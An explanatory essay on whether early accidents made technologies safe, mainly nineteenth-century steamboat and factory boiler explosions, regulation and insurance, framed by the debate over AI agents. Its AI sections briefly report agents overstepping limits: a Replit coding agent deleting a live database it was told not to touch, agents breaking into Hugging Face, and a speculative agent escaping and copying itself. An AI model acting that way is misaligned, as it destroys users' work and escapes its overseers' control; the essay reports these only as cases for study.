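# Did early accidents make technologies safe before they spread? Boilers, railways, elevators, aviation and AI agents

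## What is the claim that early accidents make a technology safe?

The claim is that people learn how to make a technology safe from its small early accidents, and that they learn most of it before the technology can cause a catastrophe. The lessons lead to the devices, rules, inspections, training and codes that keep accidents rare. Supporters generalize from steam boilers, railways, elevators and aircraft, which all killed people in their early decades and are far safer today. Aviation is the usual example. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, written by an air-safety researcher for Gizmodo, puts a passenger's risk of dying aboard a US airline below 1 in 98 million. The claim now comes up in debates about AI because AI models have started to act on people's computers with little supervision and to cause accidents there.

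### The argument as its holders would put it

A new machine fails often because nobody yet knows all the ways it can fail. Anyone can see that a boiler has burst or an aircraft has crashed, so the failures are hard to miss. While the machines are few and small, each failure hurts only a few people. The owner loses equipment and customers, the insurer pays out and raises the premium, the engineer gets a broken part to study, and the lawmaker hears from angry constituents. All of them have a reason to remove the cause. By the time the technology is big enough to kill thousands at once, they have removed the common causes of failure.

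The claim is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to be far-sighted. It also has a policy implication. If safety comes from experience, heavy restrictions in advance may prevent the experience that would have made the technology safe.

The Wright brothers are a good small-scale case, described in *Developing a technology with safety in mind* on The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology. No theory of flight was good enough to design from (the brothers threw out the published aerodynamic tables and built a wind tunnel to make their own), so they had to learn by trying. They limited the danger by flying their gliders like kites from the ground, staying low when they went up themselves, landing on sand, and leaving out the motor until they could steer. Even so, Orville Wright later crashed in a demonstration and killed his passenger, and airlines took decades more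 to achieve their safety record. The essay also includes a case that fits the argument badly, because the harm was there from the start but nobody could see it. Early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with their bare hands, unaware that the rays were harmful, and many eventually lost their hands to amputation. The essay stops short of applying the Wrights' pattern to AI.

### The learning cycle

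The learning cycle is the series of steps that lead from an accident to the prevention of similar ones. In an invented example, a firm sells a new espresso machine to 200 cafés, and one machine scalds a barista when its steam valve sticks.

1. Somebody notices. The café tells the manufacturer, instead of handing out a bandage and carrying on.
2. Somebody finds the cause. A mechanic opens the machine and sees limescale on the valve.
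3. Somebody devises a remedy, here a cheap water filter.
4. The remedy spreads, to the machines already standing in cafés as well as to those still in the factory.
5. Somebody enforces its use. Filters cost money and cafés forget them, so the insurer refuses to pay for scalds at a café without one.

The cycle can stop at any of these points. If baristas blame the scalds on their own clumsiness, it never starts. If the mechanic fits a new valve without asking why the old one stuck, the limescale comes back. Carl Macrae, a researcher at the University of Nottingham, gives two real cases from self-driving cars in a paper on the governance of AI safety. Tesla did not acknowledge the recommendations that federal investigators made after a fatal crash in 2016. Uber, after a fatal crash of its own, promised a safety management system for its test vehicles within five years, seemingly as long as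 its manufacturing partner expected to need to put large numbers of self-driving cars on the road. Both crashes were widely noticed, but the later steps of the cycle were slow.

### Exposure and the accident rate

To tell whether the cycle is working, one has to count accidents against use. Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts: passenger-miles for a railway, boiler-years for boilers, flights or flight hours for aircraft. The accident rate is the number of accidents (or deaths) divided by exposure. It follows that

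number of accidents = accident rate × exposure.

In the first year, the 200 espresso machines scald ten people, a rate of 0.05 scalds per machine-year. The filter then cuts the rate to a tenth of that, 0.005. Meanwhile the machine sells well, and soon 20,000 are in use. They now scald 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 people a year. Each machine is ten times safer, but the total number of injuries per year is ten times higher. A good deal of confusion about the history of technology comes from quoting one of these facts as if it refuted the other.

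The same sum shows why the speed of growth matters. Scale-up is the period in which a technology's use, size or power grows many times over. Suppose that use doubles every D years and that one trip round the learning cycle takes T years. Exposure then grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) during the trip. With a two-year cycle and use that doubles every year, the factor is 4, and the remedy has to cut the accident rate by three quarters merely to keep the yearly number of accidents where it was. If use doubles every six months, the factor is 16 and the cut has to be about 94 percent. So a cycle that was quick enough for a slow technology can be hopeless for a fast one, with nobody any lazier or more careless than before. (The sum also treats all accidents as equal. If the machines get bigger as well as more numerous, the count can hold steady while the harm goes up.)

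Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, write in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that US aviation keeps fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. That rate measures something different from the 1 in 98 million figure for passengers, and converting between them requires knowing how long flights last and how many people are aboard.

### What an accident with an AI agent looks like

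An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or other software. An agent with a traveller's credit card can book the wrong flight, whereas a chatbot can only recommend it. The natural unit for measuring exposure to accidents is the agent run, which is one task from start to finish.

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported an example of a minor accident in July 2025. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a project he was building, although he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit's chief executive apologised and promised within days to keep test databases separate from live ones. The harm was small and obvious and the company quickly announced a remedy, so the case fits the optimistic story about as well as any single case can. A catastrophic accident would do far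 more harm. For example, an agent that controls almost every consumer device could destroy the data on all of them, a possibility that even optimists about AI accept. Other catastrophic accidents could involve an agent in charge of a power grid or a weapon. Some of the agent incidents of 2026 fall between these extremes. In one, which the Institute for Law & AI discusses in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

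An accident is an unintended event that harms people, property or systems; a near miss could have caused harm but did not. Writers on AI disagree about how much the word "accident" covers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, includes unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a badly specified objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a narrower definition that excludes misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The wider definition works better for a comparison with boilers. If an agent breaks into a computer that its developer never meant it to touch, the developer has had an accident, even if the agent knowingly acted against the developer's intent. Neither definition includes misuse, where a person sets out to do harm.

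### Who makes the argument about AI

The best-known version of this claim comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable on less critical decisions long before anyone trusts it with consequential ones, and that a system without common sense will fail at that earlier stage. Their example is a robot sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible" that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down at once and have it redesigned.

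Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. They add that self-driving took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how much larger each round of testing could be than the last. This is an example of the historical argument, in which developers learn the lessons before a technology is scaled up because caution slows the scaling.

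Narayanan and Kapoor credit safety mostly to companies' incentives, slow adoption and regulation, not to accidents alone. They list steamboats and early aviation among the industries in which firms competed by skimping on safety, and they say that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost. In the learning cycle, people repair a technology after it has hurt someone, whereas in the paperclip example they refuse to promote a system that has failed at something small. Both mechanisms need failures that people can see while the stakes are low and that have something in common with the large ones to come.

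The two authors name exceptions. Competition might be so fierce that the usual incentives fail, one company might be so big that its mistakes are disastrous for everyone else, or an agent run by an obscure user might escape and copy itself, which they call a speculative misalignment risk. They also concede that social media went differently from transport, partly because nobody could firmly attribute its harms to a product, and that some uses of AI will resemble social media. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds a precedent from computing. Worms that spread through networks did billions of dollars of damage, and the response was better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws, without restrictions on access to computers. The authors admit that the transition was painful. The precedent concerns attackers, so it applies to accidents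 only by analogy.

### The replies

Critics dispute different steps in this argument. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most careful. A hospital may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis. But the group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital having decided to adopt it. If agents spread that way too, no one will screen out the unreliable ones before people use them. This seems a strong objection to the paperclip example but a weaker one to the general claim, since others can also learn from careless adopters' accidents.

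Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers can get past the second step of the cycle. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaky coolant line, and fifteen of the next sixteen missions worked. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning why it happened. Trial and error can also fail because of how organisations behave. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift towards disaster.

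Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their opponents signed a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do virtually everything that top humans can do. They also agree that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, that current systems should not control critical systems on their own, and that the public should learn of safety incidents quickly. Their main disagreement is about how long the normal period will last. At the time of the statement, the opponents' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it any time soon. Someone could therefore accept the whole historical argument and still think that strong AGI will arrive before early accidents have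 made AI safe.

### Two tests for the historical cases

The history of older technologies can show whether early accidents made them safe before they spread, but it cannot settle when strong AGI will arrive. To judge the role of accidents, we have to answer two questions about each case.

The argument depends on small accidents having been enough to bring about safety practices. There is some reason to doubt that they were. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) notes that many of aviation's safety practices were responses to catastrophic accidents. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, the first American law on steamboat safety, in 1838, followed the explosion of the *Moselle*, which left about 150 people dead or missing. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025), whose title refers to the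 space shuttle lost in 1986, looks for the same pattern in AI, with a public catastrophe forcing a complete rethink of safety standards.

The date of a safety law can be misleading, because engineers may have worked out the remedy years earlier from small accidents, and the disaster may only have led to its enforcement. Sometimes the push for regulation comes from commercial pressure instead. Bauranov (2026), in *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, writes that American aircraft makers asked for federal safety standards in the 1920s because people would not buy tickets for something they associated with death.

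**Did the practice come before scale-up or after it?** A remedy adopted after a technology has spread may still save many lives, but it does not show that people learned to prevent accidents before the technology spread. Bauranov reports that the accident rate in American aviation fell in the 1930s to about a tenth of the previous decade's. We can't tell from this whether the number of accidents fell without knowing how much flying increased.

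Cases where small accidents led to a remedy before scale-up support the optimist, and cases where a disaster forced one afterwards support the critic. But a disaster can also happen when a technology is not yet widespread, and frighten people into adopting a safety practice before it grows. Such a case supports a weaker claim, that societies learn in time if they can survive the disaster. A technology can also scale up more than once, first in numbers and later in power. A safety valve introduced early enough for a thousand low-pressure boilers may be useless on the first high-pressure one.

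## Did American steamboats become safer because their boilers kept exploding?

Steamboats became safer partly because their boilers kept exploding. On the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, which Americans called the western rivers, a traveller's risk of dying in a boiler explosion fell by more than half between the 1830s and the late 1840s. There was hardly any effective regulation in that period, so people had evidently learned something from the accidents. But traffic grew faster than the risk fell, so by the late 1840s explosions were killing more people in a typical year than before. The yearly toll came down only after Congress required boiler tests and licensed engineers in 1852, thirty-six years after the first deadly explosion.

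### How a boiler blows up

A large western steamboat carried up to seven boilers side by side. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the usual kind as a wrought-iron cylinder about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick and a firebox at one end. Hot gas from the fire passed through two wide pipes inside the cylinder, called flues, and boiled the water around them.

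Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* gave the pressure in a boiler that failed on the *H. R. W. Hill* in 1860 as 120 pounds per square inch and the water temperature as 345 degrees Fahrenheit. If the iron tears, the pressure drops, and some of the water flashes into steam and bursts the boiler apart.

For a thin cylinder, the stress on the iron is

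stress = pressure × radius / thickness.

Steam at 110 pounds per square inch puts a stress of 110 × 21 / 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch on the plates of a boiler of the usual size. The boiler bursts when the stress exceeds what the iron can bear. Pressure can climb if the safety valve sticks or a crew in a hurry weighs it down. Rust thins the plates, and a plate that has lost half its thickness carries twice the stress. Low water is dangerous because heat weakens iron. Water keeps the flues cool, and once its level drops below their tops, the exposed metal overheats and may fail at a pressure it could previously hold.

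White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, blames a clogged safety valve for the first explosion on these rivers, that of the *Washington* in 1816. On the *Grampus* in 1828, an assistant engineer fell asleep with a valve closed and the boilers ran short of water.

Most explosions happened at or near a landing. The pump that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped. The engineer kept the fire going anyway, because raising steam again would have taken time, and the water boiled down without being replaced. The remedy was a separately driven pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", that could feed the boilers at the dock.

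The doctor pump came into wide use only in the years just before 1852. Congress had considered a bill against raising steam at a stop without enough water as early as 1832, but failed to pass it. Between 1832 and 1852, yearly travel on the western rivers grew almost ninefold, according to the traffic estimates that Langlois and colleagues use.

### Fewer deaths per mile, more deaths per year

Older histories of the steamboat counted the dead without knowing how much people travelled. Langlois and colleagues had figures for both deaths and travel from 1825 to 1860. Denault had corrected newspaper and government lists of explosions against directories of lost vessels, and economic historians had estimated how many miles passengers and crews travelled. The unit of exposure is the person-mile, one person carried one mile.

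In 1835 the rate was 0.245 deaths per million person-miles, and people travelled 408.6 million person-miles:

0.245 × 408.6 ≈ 100 deaths.

In 1851 the rate was 0.084, over 1,791.8 million person-miles:

0.084 × 1,791.8 ≈ 150 deaths.

The death rate fell by two thirds, but the number of deaths rose by half because travel had more than quadrupled. The boats had also grown and carried more people. Nine explosions killed 100 people in 1835, and ten killed 150 in 1851.

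Deaths varied widely from year to year (31 in 1841, 105 in 1842), so it helps to pool the years. These totals come from multiplying each year's rate by its mileage and adding the results. They leave out 1830, which had the worst death rate, because its printed mileage repeats the figure for 1828.

| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
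|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 1831–38 | 2,991 | 63 | 735 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| 1839–45 | 5,866 | 61 | 450 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| 1846–52 | 11,004 | 90 | 1,107 | 0.0082 | 0.10 |
| 1853–60 | 20,752 | 47 | 578 | 0.0023 | 0.028 |

The explosion rate fell from each period to the next. The death rate dropped sharply after 1838 but crept up again in the late 1840s, when the average number of deaths rose from about 64 a year to about 158. After 1852 the average was about 72 deaths a year, with far more people travelling.

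These rates understate the danger of a trip because they cover only boiler explosions, not fires, collisions or snags (sunken trees that tore open hulls). Langlois and colleagues point out that American cars killed 0.18 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s, so steamboat boilers were not exceptionally dangerous by later standards.

The death counts are also uncertain, though those for 1860 look sound. Denault counts 111 deaths on the western rivers that year, and *Scientific American* reported an inspector's count of 80 on American steamboats generally, plus 45 on the *H. R. W. Hill*. The counts for 1852 are harder to reconcile. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* puts deaths from boiler explosions at over 700 in the eight months before the Act, whereas Denault counts 238 on the western rivers for the whole year.

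The explosion rate fell before there was a serious law, and Langlois and colleagues give most of the credit to ordinary craftsmen, who made hundreds of small improvements, such as a boiler that took three hours to clean instead of six. By the end of the 1830s most western boats used the same basic engine, so an improvement on one boat would work on another. The average boat in service was only about three years old, which must have helped, since builders could put better parts into new boats without persuading anyone to refit old ones. The share of boats with five or more owners fell from 24 percent in 1830 to 14 percent in 1860, and a sole owner has more reason to watch his engineer. Langlois and colleagues don't test that idea. It is also unclear how much the craftsmen learned from the explosions, since they were trying to get more power and less maintenance as well.

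### What the Franklin Institute disproved

People proposed good remedies early. In 1817, a year after the *Washington*'s boiler exploded, a panel in Philadelphia recommended that every steamboat have two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and that builders test boilers much as gunsmiths tested barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. The panel could not explain why boilers exploded, and the lack of an agreed cause made it easy to do nothing.

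In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at the Memphis waterfront and killed perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and applied science. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, built a small glass boiler to watch the water and a larger one of iron, and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved three popular theories about why boilers exploded.

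- Some people believed that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a hot boiler and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team showed that the water did not break down.
- Others believed that water entering an overheated boiler turned at once into steam of enormous pressure. The team injected water into hot, dry steam and found that the pressure fell, and that it fell further the more water they added.
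- Western steamboat men thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The team raised the pressure gradually and the boiler exploded anyway.

They also found that repeated heating and cooling weakened metal with no water against it. Fusible plugs were pieces of alloy meant to melt and let steam out when a boiler got too hot. But steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, so the plug no longer melted when it should. To fix this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a tube.

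This was good science, but it reached very few of the people who ran boilers. The Institute published the report in its own journal and printed 500 separate copies. Engineers on the rivers, some of whom had trained for only three months, knew from experience that low water went with explosions but didn't know why. The findings reached a wide public only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report and had 10,000 copies printed. Even so, when the *Globe* blew up at a Chicago dock in 1860, Scientific American repeated the explanation that someone had pumped water into an overheated boiler, much the same theory that Bache's team had rejected about 25 years earlier.

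### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The Institute had also recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. Congress showed no interest until January 1838, when the Senate passed a steamboat bill at President Van Buren's urging. The House refused to pass it until after the *Moselle* disaster that April (for which White gives a lower toll, 81 dead), and the bill was law by July.

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required steamboat owners to obtain a certificate for their boilers every six months. An inspector recorded whether he thought the boilers were sound, but Congress set no test or standard. The owner paid him five dollars per inspection, which Langlois and colleagues say was his only income. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful look was nearly useless without a pressure test. Federal judges appointed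 the inspectors but knew little about boilers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains that the judges had trouble finding knowledgeable inspectors because most people who understood boilers had a financial stake in building steamboats, which disqualified them under the Act.

Congress required crews to open the safety valve when they stopped at landings. This kept the pressure down, but venting steam used up water in the boiler without replacing it. Otherwise Congress relied on punishment after accidents. Negligent crew members faced up to ten years in prison for manslaughter, and in a lawsuit the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

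The U.S. Congress replaced this system with a more detailed law in August 1852, thirty-three days after the loss of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson killed at least seventy people. Once a year, an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack during the test instead of exploding. The standard new 42-inch boiler had a working limit of 110 pounds per square inch and was tested at 165. The law also required a reliable supply of feed water "whether such vessel is in motion or not", as had been proposed in 1832. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, as the Philadelphia panel had suggested in 1817.

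Inspectors now drew salaries, and owners paid inspection fees to the customs collector. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, renewed yearly, and an engineer who let the water run low could be fined, or jailed if the boiler then exploded. Licensed men also had to report defects and serious accidents or lose their licences. Nine supervising inspectors had to collect statements from experienced people about the causes of explosions, which the Treasury was to pass on to Congress. So Congress had set up a way to learn of accidents and find their causes, as well as a set of remedies.

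The Act covered only passenger boats, exempted ferries and tugs, and did not apply to factory boilers on land. Some engineers also revolted against the Evans safety guard, one of the devices the Treasury introduced under the Act (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*).

### Did the law rescue a failing system?

The historian John G. Burke thought the explosions did make steamboats safer. As Langlois and colleagues summarise his 1966 account, an unregulated industry was failing, the public was horrified, scientifically informed citizens pressed for action, and Americans slowly stopped believing that an owner's self-interest would protect his passengers. Langlois and colleagues reply that Burke never checked whether the unregulated system was failing. By their figures, it was getting safer from the start.

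To separate the law's effect from the trend, they regressed the logarithm of the yearly explosion rate on time, the average age of the fleet, crowding, and a variable that is 0 through 1852 and 1 from 1853 on. If a variable's coefficient is c, increasing that variable by one unit multiplies the rate by e^c.

The coefficient on time was −0.176, which means the explosion rate fell about 16 percent a year for a fleet of constant age and crowding. Boats became more crowded, which raised the rate in the model, and the actual fall from the late 1820s to the late 1840s was nearer 7 percent a year. The coefficient on the 1852 switch was −1.049, which puts the explosion rate about 65 percent below what the trend alone would have produced. The drop in deaths was larger, about 83 percent, but that model fits the data much less well. A similar switch for the 1838 Act never had a significant effect.

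They checked the result in several ways. When they moved the break to 1848 or 1850, the effect was no longer significant, and when they moved it to 1854 or 1856, it was weaker. A Poisson model, designed for counts of events, also showed a significant drop after 1852. A Chow test, which checks whether one equation can fit both periods, gave F = 5.31 against a critical value of 2.71. The 5.31 seems to be an error, since the sums of squares they print give about 3.9, but that is still above the critical value.

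Finally, they projected the pattern from before the law into the 1850s. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, and the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the projected rate had fallen to 0.0037, because the projection assumes that the earlier improvement would have continued, and the actual rate was 0.0022. Multiplied by the mileage, the projected rates give about 130 explosions over the eight years, compared with the 47 that happened.

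Better equipment may explain part of the improvement. The doctor pump, clear glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends all spread around 1850, just after the Commissioner of Patents had publicised the Franklin Institute's findings. The data show no significant break at 1850, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because there are just 36 yearly observations. Langlois and colleagues think the law, especially its pressure tests, probably caused the shift.

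Even so, they conclude that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their evidence is thin, because no variable in their regressions measures research and few engineers had read the findings for most of the period. They are right, contrary to Burke's view, that boilers were improving before 1852. But from 1839–45 to 1846–52 the explosion rate fell by only about a fifth while travel nearly doubled, and the death rate rose. At that pace, the yearly toll was not going to fall soon without regulation.

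### The *Sultana*

On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* estimates that the explosion, the fire and the overcrowding together killed over 1,700 people, more than any other maritime disaster in American history. Boiler explosions on the western rivers had killed about as many people in total from 1846 to 1860.

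The cause of the *Sultana* explosion was not new. The crew knew that a boiler was defective, and a boilermaker at first refused to patch it without a more extensive repair, but gave in when they pressed him. The 1852 Act already barred inspectors from approving a boiler that age or bad workmanship had made dangerous. It also penalized carrying more passengers than the certificate allowed, and anyone who sued could collect the fare plus ten dollars a head. Lax enforcement let the *Sultana* run anyway, and a corrupt contracting system rewarded overloading.

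Congress tightened the rules on boiler pressure and safety valves in 1866. In 1871 it passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board* steam vessels. The act covered vessels with and without passengers and extended licensing to captains and chief mates. The supervising inspectors, who now included an inspector-general, could make rules that had the force of law once the Treasury Secretary approved them. Every boiler also had to have a gauge, locked away from the crew, that recorded any pressure above the limit.

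## Why did factory boilers explode more often in the United States than in Europe?

The most likely reason is that hardly anybody inspected American factory boilers. The country's steamboat laws did not apply on land, so a mill owner could buy a boiler of any thickness and run it until it burst. France had set rules for boilers in 1823, and British insurance companies had sent engineers to inspect them since 1859. Many American boilers were also in remote sawmills, where they got little maintenance.

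*The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, a background paper for the World Bank by the historian Fressoz, gives these yearly rates for 1882 to 1892. The last column is deaths divided by explosions.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
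| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

An American boiler had about a 1 in 500 chance of exploding in a given year, and a German one about 1 in 4,500. Fressoz does not explain how Germany achieved the lowest rate.

The countries may have counted explosions differently. From 1882 British law required reports even of explosions that hurt nobody, which might be why British explosions look only half as deadly as French ones. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company's count included boilers on locomotives, fire engines and vessels. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* printed the company's figures for 1880: 170 explosions, 259 people killed and 555 injured. Those boilers accounted for 33 of the explosions. If the American rate in the table includes such boilers in the same proportion, removing them lowers it from 20 to about 16, which is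 still more than three times the British rate.

### The French formula

France regulated boilers before any had exploded there. In 1823 the Minister of the Interior heard about explosions in England and the United States and decided to ban high-pressure steam engines near homes, which meant banning them from cities. Industrialists protested, partly because high-pressure engines used less coal. The government then asked the Academy of Sciences for rules that would let the engines stay, and a commission that included Laplace and Ampère proposed some.

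The king signed the *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* that October. It covered engines that worked at more than two atmospheres. A boiler first had to survive a water-pressure test at five times its working pressure, while Congress required only one and a half times in 1852. It needed two safety valves, each able to release the steam alone, and the owner had to keep one of them in a locked cage. It also needed two alloy plates, one that melted at 10 degrees Celsius above the steam's rated temperature and one that melted at 20 degrees above. Nobody could live or work above the boiler room, and a wall a metre thick had to separate it from the neighbours. The instructions issued with the ordinance recommended putting potatoes in the boiler to stop sediment from hardening. A government mining engineer visited at least once a year and pressed for boilers that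 had become dangerous to be scrapped.

In 1828 the government added a formula for the thickness of the plates:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness, d is the boiler's diameter and n is its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. Fressoz believes this was the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object. He leaves out the units, but they can be inferred from a Belgian rule in the *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ*, t = 0.0216 × D × P + 0.12, where t is in inches, D is in feet and P is the pressure above that of the outside air. If the French t is in millimetres and d in centimetres, converting the French formula to inches and feet gives 0.0216 × D × P + 0.118, which matches the Belgian rule after rounding.

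The formula subtracts 1 from n because the outside air pushes back on the boiler with a pressure of one atmosphere. The extra 3 millimetres are the same at any pressure and were presumably an allowance for rust. A boiler one metre across, working at five atmospheres, needed plates of

0.018 × 100 × (5 − 1) + 3 = 10.2 millimetres.

The usual Mississippi steamboat boiler was 42 inches (106.7 centimetres) across and had a working limit of 110 pounds per square inch, or about 7.5 atmospheres above the outside air pressure. The French formula gives a plate thickness of 17.4 millimetres for such a boiler, but the American plates were a quarter of an inch (6.4 millimetres) thick.

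French officials wanted thick plates so that a boiler would still be strong after years of wear. They used a safety factor of ten, meaning the boiler should in theory bear ten times its working load. But their engineers had little time for maintenance, and their yearly visit covered only the outside of the boiler. The industrial society of Mulhouse refused to lock up the second safety valve because then nobody could check whether it had stuck. An 1830 manual criticized the law for protecting owners who obeyed the rules, although most accidents came from poor maintenance. After an explosion, the mining engineers often blamed the workers, since a boiler in bad condition would have reflected badly on their own inspections.

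It is hard to say how many explosions the French rules prevented. Fressoz's yearly rates begin in 1864, and in the 1860s France and Britain both had about 6 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, though Britain had no thickness rule. But by then the French government had left so much of the inspection to industrialists that nobody really applied the standard, and in 1865 it dropped the thickness rule and the annual visits. French owners had also taken up high-pressure engines sooner than British owners, which should have made their boilers more dangerous. The evidence is better for gas storage tanks, which France regulated in the same period. Around 1820 some London gasworks kept their gas in huge sacks or old beer barrels, and London did not adopt the French practices until 1872.

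Fressoz thinks the French rules probably encouraged progress, although British industrialists argued that fixed standards would soon be obsolete and would hold it back. The French formula for wall thickness allowed narrower vessels to have thinner walls. At ten atmospheres, a boiler one metre across needed plates of 19.2 millimetres, but a tube ten centimetres across needed only 4.6. Fressoz credits the rule with encouraging the water-tube boiler, which Julien Belleville developed after 1850 and advertised as explosion-proof. The Royal Navy later bought it for its cruisers. British boilers were 30 to 40 percent cheaper than French ones in 1860, but French makers attributed the difference to the price of materials and the larger scale of British workshops.

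France could act early partly because it had only about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s. Britain already had thousands of boilers by 1817, when Parliament first considered regulating those on steamboats. Applying a standard to every boiler would have been impractical, and exempting existing ones would have given their owners an unfair advantage. This counts against the idea that a country should wait for its own accidents before regulating, because by the time it has had many, it usually has many machines to replace. France still learned from explosions, but from those in other countries.

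### British owners and their insurers

Britain had many boiler explosions to learn from. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports 104 explosions on land in the 1840s, with 209 deaths, and 483 in the 1860s, with 710 deaths. The early records are incomplete, so the true increase was smaller. People put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector found a twelve-year-old in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

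Everyone noticed the explosions, but often nobody established the cause. The only official inquiry was a coroner's inquest, which was held only if someone had died. Jurors knew little about boilers and almost always called the death accidental. Coroners were unsure who would pay for an engineer's evidence. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that boilers were the other's responsibility. Owners also had little to fear from the courts. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that only the people hurt in an explosion seemed to suffer much.

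In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn began recruiting mill owners for what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, whose inspectors would visit members' boilers and advise on repairs. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". He refused to offer insurance because he thought it would make owners careless. But many owners wanted it, and in 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found the first boiler insurance company. By 1865 the company insured more than 10,000 boilers, while the association never had more than 2,000 on its books in that decade.

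Fairbairn's worry was partly mistaken, because the insurers mostly sold inspection. The first company charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and 3 shillings for insurance. Insurance engineers visited up to five times a year and looked inside the boiler once. They tracked corrosion and proposed repairs, so an owner could learn from a precursor (a small failure with the same cause as a possible large one) before the boiler burst. The first company's chief engineer also published reports on common defects and on explosions and their likely causes, according to Elton Engineering Books, a bookseller that has handled a set of them.

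In the 1860s, about 2 in every 10,000 insured boilers exploded each year, compared with 6 in every 10,000 for Britain as a whole. Several things besides inspection could explain the difference.

- Careful owners were more likely to buy insurance. A witness told the committee in 1870 that the firms paying for inspection kept their boilers in good order anyway.
- An insurer could not shut down a dangerous boiler. It could only refuse to renew the policy, and some rejected boilers stayed in use and later exploded. Dropping them improved the insurers' record without making the public safer.
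- Nobody had counted Britain's boilers. Fressoz cites insurers' estimates of 80,000 to 90,000 for the 1860s, while the committee heard estimates of 100,000 to 200,000. Britain had 66 explosions in 1870, which is 6.6 per 10,000 if there were 100,000 boilers but only 3.3 if there were 200,000.

Insured boilers were not always inspected thoroughly, either. *Steam Boilers*, a newspaper report of 1880, describes an insured boiler that exploded at Halifax after more than four years without an internal examination. Owners put off these examinations because stopping a boiler reduced production. The complaint came from the Manchester association, which was competing with the insurers.

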